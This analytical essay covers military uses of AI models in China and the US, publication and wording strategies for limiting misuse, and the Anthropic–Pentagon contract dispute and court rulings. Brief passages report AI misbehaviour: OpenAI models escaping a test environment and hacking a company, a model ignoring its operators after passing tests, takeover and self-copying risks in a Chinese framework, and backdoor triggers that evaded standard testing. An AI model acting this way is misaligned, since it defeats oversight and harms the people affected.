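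Fine-tuning a model like Llama takes much less data than its initial training. In 2023, Stanford researchers used only 52,000 examples to turn Llama into a useful chatbot. Joelle Pineau, a vice president at Meta, called ChatBIT's 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models, but the comparison is misleading because Llama had already been through that stage of training. The number of records is therefore a poor guide to how good ChatBIT was.

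Meta's terms prohibit military use, and the company called any use by the PLA unauthorised. But a 13-billion-parameter model takes up about 26 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on one data-centre chip, and it can run without any connection to Meta. In a separate paper, two researchers at a Chinese state aircraft manufacturer described using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare.

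In 2025 the PLA's interest shifted to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models are also open. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of notices over six months on a PLA purchasing website that asked for tools based on DeepSeek. The site publishes around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months, so even 90 such notices would be one in 50,000. Private companies won most of the contracts. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned its rival Qwen (NDTV, *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*). It could not verify all the tenders that Cheung and Lau had seen (Taipei Times, 2025).

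A tender that lists only "DeepSeek" may not identify the model. DeepSeek made some smaller models by training versions of Llama and Qwen on R1's answers, so a unit that buys one of these could still be using Meta's work.

Product announcements are even vaguer. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco presented the P60, a vehicle that can carry out support tasks by itself at 50 km/h and is "powered by DeepSeek", according to OODA Loop's *How China could use DeepSeek for an era of war*. The phrase might mean that a language model steers the vehicle, or that the model only interprets the crew's instructions while ordinary software drives.

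### Chinese doubts about reliability and control

Chinese military researchers have praised DeepSeek for needing less computing power, running on Chinese chips and combining data from radars, satellites and drones. One paper described the model as about an eighth the size of GPT-4 and small enough for a drone. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, and the full DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes even at one byte each.

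Cheung and Lau also report serious criticism from experts at a PLA artillery academy, who considered R1 too large for small autonomous platforms. They preferred V3, which they described as more compact, but warned that it sometimes gave unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. The size comparison is wrong, because R1 is V3 after further training and has the same number of parameters. Either the experts made this mistake or Cheung and Lau introduced it when summarising them.

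Other evaluators complained of varying response times, results they could not reproduce on a disrupted network, and tests too small to support firm conclusions. Some worried that enemies could manipulate an open model, or that officers would be unable to explain a decision that had led to deaths. Supporters of DeepSeek proposed verification across several sites, watermarks and stronger login checks as safeguards. These would help against spies and tampering, but would do little if an untampered model recommended attacking the wrong target.

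The PLA's command culture could make it either more or less willing to adopt autonomous systems. According to Kania, senior officers often distrust their subordinates and sometimes bypass several ranks to give orders directly. Software that lets them make more decisions personally would suit them. But they may also distrust software that acts on its own, especially because the army must stay loyal to the Communist Party and a program's output may not be. In 2017, for example, Tencent shut down two chatbots after they criticised the party.

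Chinese state documents discuss a more general loss of control. The AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024 by a national standards committee, warns that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from people. This warning is much closer to Bostrom's worry than anything in Trump's order on "super intelligence". A second version of the framework, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles.

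The committee, however, has no authority over the PLA. The closest equivalents for military AI are diplomatic statements. In December 2021 China told other governments at the UN that people must keep control of the relevant weapons and that major powers should not seek absolute military advantage through AI. China's narrow definition of unacceptable weapons makes the promise of human control easy to keep, and PLA writers openly hope for the kind of advantage the statement opposes. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither government announced a way to verify this.

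Chinese officials and officers therefore know about the danger, and Americans who say China will ignore it are wrong about what the Chinese write. Chinese publications cannot show whether the military would delay a useful weapon because of it.

### What open sources can establish

Each kind of Chinese text supports a different conclusion:

| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
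| Leader's speech or white paper | The official direction | When and how units will follow it |
| Newspaper or journal article | That editors accept an idea | Whether commanders share it |
| Technical paper | That researchers say they built or tested something | Whether it works outside their test |
| Purchasing notice | That a unit wanted to buy something | Whether it arrived and anybody uses it |
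| Arms fair or press release | What a seller wants people to believe | How much of the work the AI does |

*“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020) acknowledges that it is difficult to judge the sophistication of weapons that Chinese companies advertise as autonomous. *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) concludes that nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its current forces.

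Analysts may underestimate the PLA because secret projects do not appear on a public purchasing site. They may overestimate it if they believe researchers and companies, who have reasons to exaggerate. In 1961 satellite photographs settled how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but a photograph of a Chinese command post would not show whether the officers inside use a language model or follow its advice.

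## How researchers have used wording and publication choices to limit misuse

Meta's terms forbade military use of Llama, but Chinese researchers built a military chatbot on it. Once a model or paper is public, its authors can do little about who uses it. Researchers have therefore tried to limit misuse before release by choosing what to publish, when to publish it and how to describe it. Withholding or delaying work helps only if rivals cannot quickly repeat it, and careful wording helps only if officials keep that wording.

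### Delaying and withholding

An information hazard, as defined by Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, is a risk that true information will cause harm, or help somebody cause it, when it spreads. Three of the many kinds he lists matter most for AI:

- A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genome of a deadly virus. The downloadable weights of a model that can hack would be another example.
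- An idea hazard lies in a general idea, because a skilled developer can work out the rest. Merely showing that something is possible can have the same effect, since it tells rivals that the effort will pay off.
- An attention hazard arises when somebody points out which of many known facts is most useful for doing harm, and so saves an adversary the search.

Withholding research can create an attention hazard by drawing notice to it. A company that holds back a model usually has to say why, and in doing so it publicizes what the model can do. Silence can also draw attention, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the secret is valuable.

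Withholding research had mixed results for nuclear physicists during the Second World War. In 1940 Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. German physicists, misled by their own tests on impure graphite, turned to heavy water, which was much scarcer. But in 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that the United States was working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too.

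OpenAI tried to limit misuse of GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, by delaying the release of its larger versions. When it announced the model in February 2019, it released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or flood social media with abuse. It released the next two versions in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

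According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI gave four outside research groups early access to GPT-2 during those nine months. One, at the Middlebury Institute, studied how terrorists might use the model, and another, at Cornell, found that larger models brought diminishing returns in fooling human readers. OpenAI also monitored online forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It saw some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no clear sign that anyone was doing so, and the people discussing it seemed to understand little about the technology. Solaiman and colleagues attributed this talk to press coverage of the original announcement. The warning had therefore created an attention hazard, though apparently a small one, and the talk had declined by mid-May.

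OpenAI knew much less about states. Skilled groups with government backing are hard to observe, and OpenAI admitted that it could not devote significant resources to countering them. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, and its staff had spoken about GPT-2 in Congress and at the Global Engagement Center, a State Department office that countered foreign propaganda. The staged release was never meant to keep the model from governments.

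OpenAI's delay in releasing the largest version of GPT-2 would soon have lost its value anyway, because students in Munich and at Brown University had replicated the model before that release. The Munich student, Connor Leahy, decided not to publish his version after talking to other researchers. The Brown group published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. A delay also works only if the weights stay secret. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service before it released the weights, but somebody leaked them within 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

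GPT-2's staged release was most successful as an example to other developers. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their own text generator, GROVER, in increments, and the company Hugging Face kept some of its language models private. But when a developer withholds a model, outsiders cannot check the developer's claims about it. The developer also chooses who gets early access, so an auditor who reports something unflattering may fear losing that access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board" could choose who gets access instead. Bostrom warns more generally that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

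By 2026 developers were withholding models with much more dangerous abilities. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview gave some defenders time to fix weaknesses in their software, but the head start was short because an OpenAI model matched Mythos Preview's first test results about a month later. The National Security Agency also used Mythos Preview. Restricting a model to trusted users can therefore concentrate access within the state, because developers find it hard to refuse a government customer.

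Published findings also became scarcer; for example, the American AI standards centre stopped releasing its safety reports. There can be good reasons not to publish instructions for an attack, but the public cannot tell whether officials are being careful or hiding an embarrassing result.

### Choosing another comparison

Comparisons used to describe AI usually imply a policy response. Calling AI an arms race implies building faster, and calling AGI a new atomic bomb implies another Manhattan Project. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) therefore asked what researchers could do about race rhetoric, and suggested describing AI in ways that encourage collaboration and responsible progress. The paper shared the best-paper award at a leading conference on AI ethics. Eight years later, the US interior secretary, Doug Burgum, was still saying that America "cannot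 lose to China in the AI arms race", in a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026).

The most popular peaceful alternative is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954. Its founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results. Scientists who want a "CERN for AI", such as Gary Marcus, hope countries could share the cost of research and direct it towards the public good. But a laboratory that had to publish everything would be a poor place to study models that can hack or help build weapons. Officials have also used the phrase to mean something different. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen compared a European plan to a CERN for AI, but the plan was a 20-billion-euro fund for huge data centres, which would pool resources to help European companies compete and catch up in AI.

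The term "arms control" appeals to people who think AI is dangerous, but it also implies that AI is a weapon. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control fits AGI badly. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same AI model can serve a hospital or an army. The collection includes a proposal for an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications, though countries outside it may not find the word "cartel" much more attractive than "arms control".

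Another approach is to accept officials' comparison of AI to the space race and add the cooperation it leaves out. The Strategist's *Collaboration, not competition, should shape AI governance* points out that the space race also led to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which called the exploration of space "the province of all mankind". The Americans and the Soviets signed it two years before the Moon landing, while they were still competing. An official who likes the comparison would find this harder to dismiss than an appeal to stop competing altogether.

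Some writers prefer more exact terms to friendlier ones. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* introduces "DSA-AI", short for decisive strategic advantage AI, for the kind of system that advocates of racing want the United States to build. The term would keep readers from confusing ordinary AI investment with a bid for world domination, but ministers are unlikely to use the abbreviation in speeches. Chatham House (2023) proposes judging a country's progress by the openness and transparency of its institutions as well as the scale of its technology.

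With so many alternatives to the race metaphor, no single one has caught on. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, studied a 300,000-word sample of how people in Britain, the EU and the United States talk about AI. People in the industry consistently described it as a journey or race, while advocates and academics used many different frames. Stone published the study on his own website, so it may not have had independent review. Harding (2026), a collection of essays led by a former head of policy at DeepMind, seems to fit the pattern. Its contributors agree that talk of an arms race can become self-fulfilling, but each writes from a different field and viewpoint, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Meanwhile, Transformer reports that companies promote the idea of a race in newspaper advertisements and at hearings.

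The phrase "meaningful human control" shows that a new term can succeed at least in part, because "control" remained in the governments' draft text on autonomous weapons, although diplomats removed "meaningful". Unlike most alternatives to "arms race", the phrase described something specific that governments could be asked to do. But researchers who insist on their own vocabulary risk losing influence, because an official who believes the race is real may stop listening to people who refuse to call it a race.

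### Disclaimers

An author can also state how readers should not use a text. The introduction to *AI 2027* says the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation", and a footnote adds that its writers hope it will not happen. A box just before the story splits into two endings says the writers do not recommend the slowdown ending either. They thought slowing down was better than racing, but disagreed with many of the characters' choices in both endings.

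No official is known to have repeated these disclaimers. When asked about a pause, Vice President Vance, who had read the story, wondered whether Americans would end up "enslaved" to Chinese-run AI if China kept going. Some readers saw this as proof that the story had failed, since Vance had come away worried about China instead of the AI. Others were encouraged that a vice president had not dismissed a pause outright. The second view has some merit, because Vance said he did not know, and politicians are usually quicker to rule out unpopular ideas. But he had been asked about a pause, so his answer does not prove that he got the idea from the story.

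The scenario's form weakened its disclaimers. A Chinese competitor is close behind the American company for much of the story, and characters cite it whenever somebody proposes slowing down. One co-author, the blogger Scott Alexander, also rewrote the text to make it more engaging. This helped the scenario reach people who would never read a technical forecast, but Bostrom had warned of what he called an evocation hazard, meaning that vivid descriptions can provoke reactions that dry prose would not. A reader may remember that Chinese spies stole an American model long after forgetting a box about what the writers recommend.

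In November 2025, six months after Vance's interview, the writers added a note to prevent misunderstandings about their dates. Only people who went back to the website would have seen it.

They had also left officials without a plan. A minister who reads a disclaimer learns what the author does not want, but may then choose a policy he already favours. Kokotajlo and several colleagues published their own plan, "AI 2040", in July 2026. He described it to Lawfare as "not a prediction, it's a recommendation". In this scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the writers want a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries develop AI gradually and each government can check on the other.

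Within a month, Kokotajlo also regretted that almost nothing important happens in that story until China agrees to a deal, since an official could read this as a reason to wait for China. He told Lawfare that serious domestic rules would probably come first and make a deal more likely. He also argued, in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing down the United States would slow down China too.

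Bostrom had made a similar argument about military research in 2011. If a rival can copy every generation of a weapon except the newest, a country that develops two generations a year instead of one stays only one generation ahead, and both countries reach the most destructive weapons in half the time. The leader may therefore be safer advancing only fast enough to keep an acceptable lead. Unlike an appeal to cooperation, this argument should interest someone who cares only about national advantage. But it fails if the rival can make the same discoveries by itself, and nobody knows how far Chinese companies could get without American research to follow.

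### Collective statements

A joint statement makes it harder for officials to dismiss a warning as one person's opinion. It also shows researchers that their colleagues share their concerns. But to attract many signatures, its drafters usually have to leave out whatever the signatories disagree about.

| Statement | What its signatories or author asked for | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk, May 2023 | Make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged a potential for catastrophic harm that November |
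| Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibit its development until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support | No major government adopted a ban; some members of Congress proposed a pause or a ban |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research | President Trump rejected a slowdown in September; Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents |
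| Dario Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on pace within the industry, and global cooperation | Trump rejected a slowdown; six companies signed a voluntary accord with him that included independent auditors |

The 2023 statement had the clearest effect on what governments said. Hundreds of scientists and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed its single sentence. Their concern was common in the field. In a survey described in TIME, nearly half of more than 550 AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if people built high-level machine intelligence. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted the sentence a week before the Bletchley summit, though he added that people need not lose sleep over the risk. But the statement proposed no measures, so a government could agree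 with it and still adopt almost any policy, as Britain did when it later shifted its focus from AI safety to security.

The 2025 statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, was much more specific. Its supporters ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. They asked for a ban and set two conditions for lifting it. A year later, Representative Yassamin Ansari proposed a permanent ban. She may not have taken the idea from the statement, but the difference is a reminder that allies can drop conditions as easily as opponents can. By then Trump's renaming of AI had also made the statement's main term less clear.

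The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that the world might need "the option to buy time" and asks the US government to help develop the means of doing so, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz explains why this wording attracted so many signatures. Employees could sign without believing that it was time to act or accepting any particular account of how AI might kill people. "Pacing" also avoided the associations of "pause" and "shutdown". He complains that opponents ignored these distinctions from the start.

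Some neutral readers also missed these conditions. In *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) reported for CNN that the employees had urged the government to slow AI down, although she quoted their more careful request in the next paragraph. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, came closer by describing a request for tools to slow AI if necessary. CNN's headline left out that condition without any official's involvement.

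The letter was still well received within the industry. The number of signatories rose from 1,134 at launch to 1,293 within days, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*, and Amodei was among the new names. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, which probably made it easier to sign. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival company, signed but warned that a badly implemented scheme could make things worse.

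The drafters gained this support by keeping the text vague. They did not specify what level of danger should prompt a slowdown or who would decide. They also wrote that every company and country was under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. This is accurate, but an official who wants to keep racing can quote it as an excuse.

In his September essay, Amodei came closer to asking for action. He offered to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic regardless of what other companies did, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. In the White House accord later that month, the administration accepted something close to Amodei's easiest request by including independent auditors, but rejected his main one, a limit on pace. The accord cannot be credited to the essay alone, because the companies' hacking incidents had already created demand for outside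 checks.

### Whether warnings attract armies

Some critics think that talk of catastrophe attracts military interest, because a superintelligence that could overpower humanity could presumably also overpower an enemy. Officials can accept that AI could be this powerful but ignore the danger, as the US–China commission did when it proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI without any measures to control the result. Bostrom acknowledged that studying such risks might do more harm than good, though he hoped it would not.

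The history of military AI only partly supports this objection. DARPA's planners in 1983 and the Chinese officers who followed AlphaGo did not need a warning about extinction to become interested in AI. Warnings probably have more influence on which projects officials ask for than on whether they become interested. The commission seems unlikely to have proposed a crash programme for AGI if nobody had been predicting that AGI would arrive soon and change the balance of power.

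Superintelligence would remain a political subject even if researchers stopped discussing it, because companies would go on advertising powerful AI and the race to build it. The researchers' silence could also lower the quality of the debate. Bostrom describes a "signaling hazard", in which serious academics fear for their reputations and so avoid a topic that attracts cranks. If careful researchers avoided superintelligence for that reason, ministers would hear about it mainly from enthusiasts and salespeople.

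Researchers who warn about AI can choose to stress its unreliability rather than its power. Generals who read that AI will be the most powerful weapon in history have a reason to hurry. If they read instead that a model passed its tests and then ignored its operators, they have a reason to wait, or at least to test it again. Stressing unreliability does not guarantee caution, as Pete Hegseth's remark about imperfect alignment showed.

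## Refusals, pledges and contract limits on military use

Careful wording and delayed publication do little to limit how an army uses technology it already has. Some scientists have therefore refused military work, and some companies have limited military use of their technology through public pledges or contract terms. In 2026 the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a supply chain risk because of one such contract.

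### Scientists who refused

In January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* published a letter by Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the war. A scientist at an aircraft company had asked him for a copy of a wartime paper for work on guided missiles. Wiener refused, and said he would publish nothing more that might "do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists". He conceded that the government owned the paper and could hand it over without him. The paper came out as a book in 1949, which made his methods available to engineers who wanted them. Wiener kept away from military funding for the rest of his life.

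Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) grew out of discussions in 1981 among researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory about nuclear war. Its members warned that DARPA's Strategic Computing programme would make commanders depend on software that could fail in situations its designers had not foreseen. DARPA went ahead with the programme, but CPSR gave worried programmers a place to publish and speak until it closed in 2013.

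David Parnas, a leading software engineer, had advised the US Navy for years and did not object to military work as such. In 1985 he joined a panel on computing for President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against nuclear missiles. He resigned that June and submitted eight short essays arguing that nobody could write trustworthy software for the shield.

His argument started from a difference between software and other engineering. If a bridge holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes, it will hold 15. A program that works in two cases can still fail in a case between them, because one wrong instruction may matter only under a particular combination of conditions. Testing every combination is impractical. A program with 60 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2⁶⁰ combinations, about 1.2 × 10¹⁸, and testing them all at a million a second would take more than 36,000 years.

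Programmers make large systems dependable mainly by using them and fixing what goes wrong. The missile shield would get its first full use in a nuclear war, which would leave no time for fixes. Its designers would also have to predict decoys Soviet engineers had built to fool them, and the software would have to keep working while the enemy destroyed its sensors and computers. Parnas did not expect AI to help, because the rules in expert systems tended to be inconsistent and incomplete.

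The rest of the panel replied that the software was feasible if designers split the system into parts that needed little coordination. Other defenders said the shield did not have to be perfect. Stopping 900 of 1,000 warheads would not protect cities, but it might spoil a surprise attack on American missile silos. Neither reply solved the problem that the system's first real test would be in war. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged that the software had a significant chance of failing catastrophically the first time the system was used. Parnas's resignation had given critics in Congress and the universities a technical argument, but the SDI programme continued until 1993.

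Thousands of AI and robotics researchers, including Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, signed a 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons organised by the Future of Life Institute. They warned that these weapons would become cheap and spread to terrorists and dictators because they need no rare materials. They asked for a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control, and compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons.

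The letter's signatories asked governments to act but did not promise to turn down any work themselves. In 2018 the same institute organised a pledge whose signatories, again including Hassabis, promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Governments kept discussing such weapons at the UN without banning them, and a signatory's personal promise did not restrict what their employer could sell.

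### Google and OpenAI

In 2018, Google employees learned that the company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone video. Several thousand signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google's management announced that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year. Days later, the company published AI principles. Among the applications it said it would not pursue were weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance that violated international norms.

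The protest worked because Google depended on engineers whom its rivals would gladly hire, and because the contract was small. But other companies took over the work on Maven, and the software grew into one of the Pentagon's main AI systems for finding targets. The phrase "principal purpose" also let Google sell an army a general image-recognition service without breaking its pledge, because such a service has no particular purpose. Google said from the start that it would keep working with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

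Google dropped the list in February 2025, after six years and eight months. Hassabis, who had signed both the 2015 letter and the 2018 pledge, was one of the two executives who announced the change. They cited global competition for AI leadership and said that democracies should lead, the race argument officials had been making since 2018. Employees had less power to object by then. In April 2024, Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

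Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" applications by name. The company then removed those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop or use weapons. It said some national security work fitted its mission, such as a project with DARPA to secure open-source software. By December it was working with the defence company Anduril on systems to defend against drone attacks, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Meta, whose terms Chinese military researchers had ignored, exempted American national security agencies from its own ban on military use in November 2024.

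A company can withdraw a pledge or edit a usage policy on its own, but it needs the other party's agreement to change the same words in a contract, and Anthropic relied on that requirement.

### Anthropic's two limits

The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon gave the company clearance for top-secret work, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users got Claude Gov, a version with looser rules than the public one, and could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms for military use had always prohibited mass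 surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what military users typed, and it could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, the company would probably have learned of it from the press.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and demanded new terms that would allow "all lawful uses". Such a clause, often called "any lawful use", lets the government do anything the law allows, regardless of the developer's usage policy. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, traded emails and draft clauses from December to March. Hegseth's January memo required the clause in every Pentagon AI contract.

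Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He said Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. Better models could one day make that claim false. On surveillance, he said that existing law was not written to address what AI made possible. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records from data brokers. If an analyst needs an hour to turn them into a profile of one person, a million profiles would take one analyst about 500 working years. If 10,000 copies of a model each finish a profile in a minute, the job takes 100 minutes. Every step could be lawful, so a contract that allowed all lawful uses would allow the agency to build all million profiles.

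Anthropic also told the Pentagon that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Hegseth's complaint that the company was imposing its own views therefore had some basis, although Anthropic supported those views with technical arguments that he did not answer.

An operation abroad added to the mistrust. Press accounts in the court record identify it as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), a report on the conservative news site RedState. Michael said that an Anthropic executive talking to a software supplier had questioned the use of Claude in the operation. Lin could not tell from the evidence whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or that the operation was right. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

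Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats conflicted, since the second would have forced Anthropic to keep supplying a model that the first treated as a danger.

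Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on civilian work. He gave the Pentagon up to six months to switch to another supplier. On 3 March he signed designations under two supply chain laws. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

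### What rivals accepted

xAI had reportedly agreed to all lawful uses of Grok on classified networks earlier that week. OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work within hours of the break with Anthropic. Sam Altman said that it included a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, and that the Pentagon already reflected both principles in law and policy. In a memo to his staff, which a news site later published, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

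OpenAI's and Anthropic's limits sound alike, but a change of policy would affect them differently. If a supplier forbids only what law and Pentagon policy already forbid, its limit weakens whenever officials loosen the policy. Anthropic's wording would have stayed the same even if the Pentagon had rewritten its directive on autonomous weapons, which is why the Pentagon objected to it.

### Why two courts disagreed

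Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. The company could sue under one in an ordinary federal court in California, but Congress had assigned cases under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit).

In March, Judge Lin suspended the designation challenged in her court. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered that case. Its judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against having courts manage the Pentagon's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August, but on 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC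 v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
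| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Did the Pentagon punish it for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Did it get a fair hearing? | No, it needed notice beforehand | Yes, notice and a chance to respond afterwards were enough |

The disagreement over the definition stems from the wording of the laws. Congress passed the older law because it feared suppliers might slip faulty or malicious code into military systems. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Lin concluded that a company that argues openly about contract terms is not a covert saboteur.

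Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, said he did not dispute that conclusion but was applying a broader law. He used the dictionary definition of "manipulate", which is to arrange, operate or control something. Under that reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. RedState reports that Katsas called such manipulation a "certainty", not just a risk. He accepted that the company acted with "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

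Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, relying on a standard rule that a general phrase at the end of a list in a statute covers only things like those before it. Under the same rule, a courthouse sign that bans "knives, guns and other objects" does not apply to wristwatches. She argued that "otherwise manipulate", which follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", should mean something subversive or deceptive. The majority replied that the law also uses "manipulate" to describe the effect on a product, where the word need not imply a bad motive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, supports Henderson's result on different grounds, arguing that Congress's own explanations of the law describe different threats from those the majority took from dictionary definitions.

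As Henderson pointed out, the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces restrictions officials dislike, even lawful ones applied in good faith. The National Law Review adds the ordinary cases of a company that can cut off software when a customer doesn't pay and one that can send out updates. Every developer of a frontier model also trains it to refuse some requests, and even a developer that retrains a model to satisfy Trump's order against "woke AI" is manipulating it in the dictionary sense. The definition therefore does not distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI or xAI. A secretary must also find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are unavailable, but the judges accepted Hegseth's wish for a "clean break" over a slower review of each use.

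### The facts behind the rulings

Both courts looked at much the same events, so the different laws do not explain why they disagreed about free speech. Lin noted that Anthropic had worked under its two limits for two years while the Pentagon praised it. Nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. Michael's memo justifying the designation then cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The government answered that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused privately, and that it would hardly have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. Lin took the negotiations as a sign that officials were ready to make a deal once they had made an example of the company.

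Katsas found no link between the company's advocacy and its exclusion, because the Pentagon had tolerated Amodei's public warnings for years and acted only after he rejected a term it considered essential. That reasoning is fair for the warnings in general, but it doesn't explain Michael's remark about the press. Lin's account fits his memo and the public insults better, at least for the designation she was judging.

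The courts also differed over what Anthropic could do to a model in use. Michael had written that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. In California, the government backed away from this claim after Anthropic produced evidence that it had no such access. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but argued that Anthropic could secretly build its moral views into a future one. Lin replied that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new model and decide when to install it.

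Her reply is weaker than it looks, because standard tests missed harmful triggers that Anthropic's researchers had deliberately trained into models. But a dishonest employee at any AI company could plant such a trigger, and an "any lawful use" clause would not prevent it.

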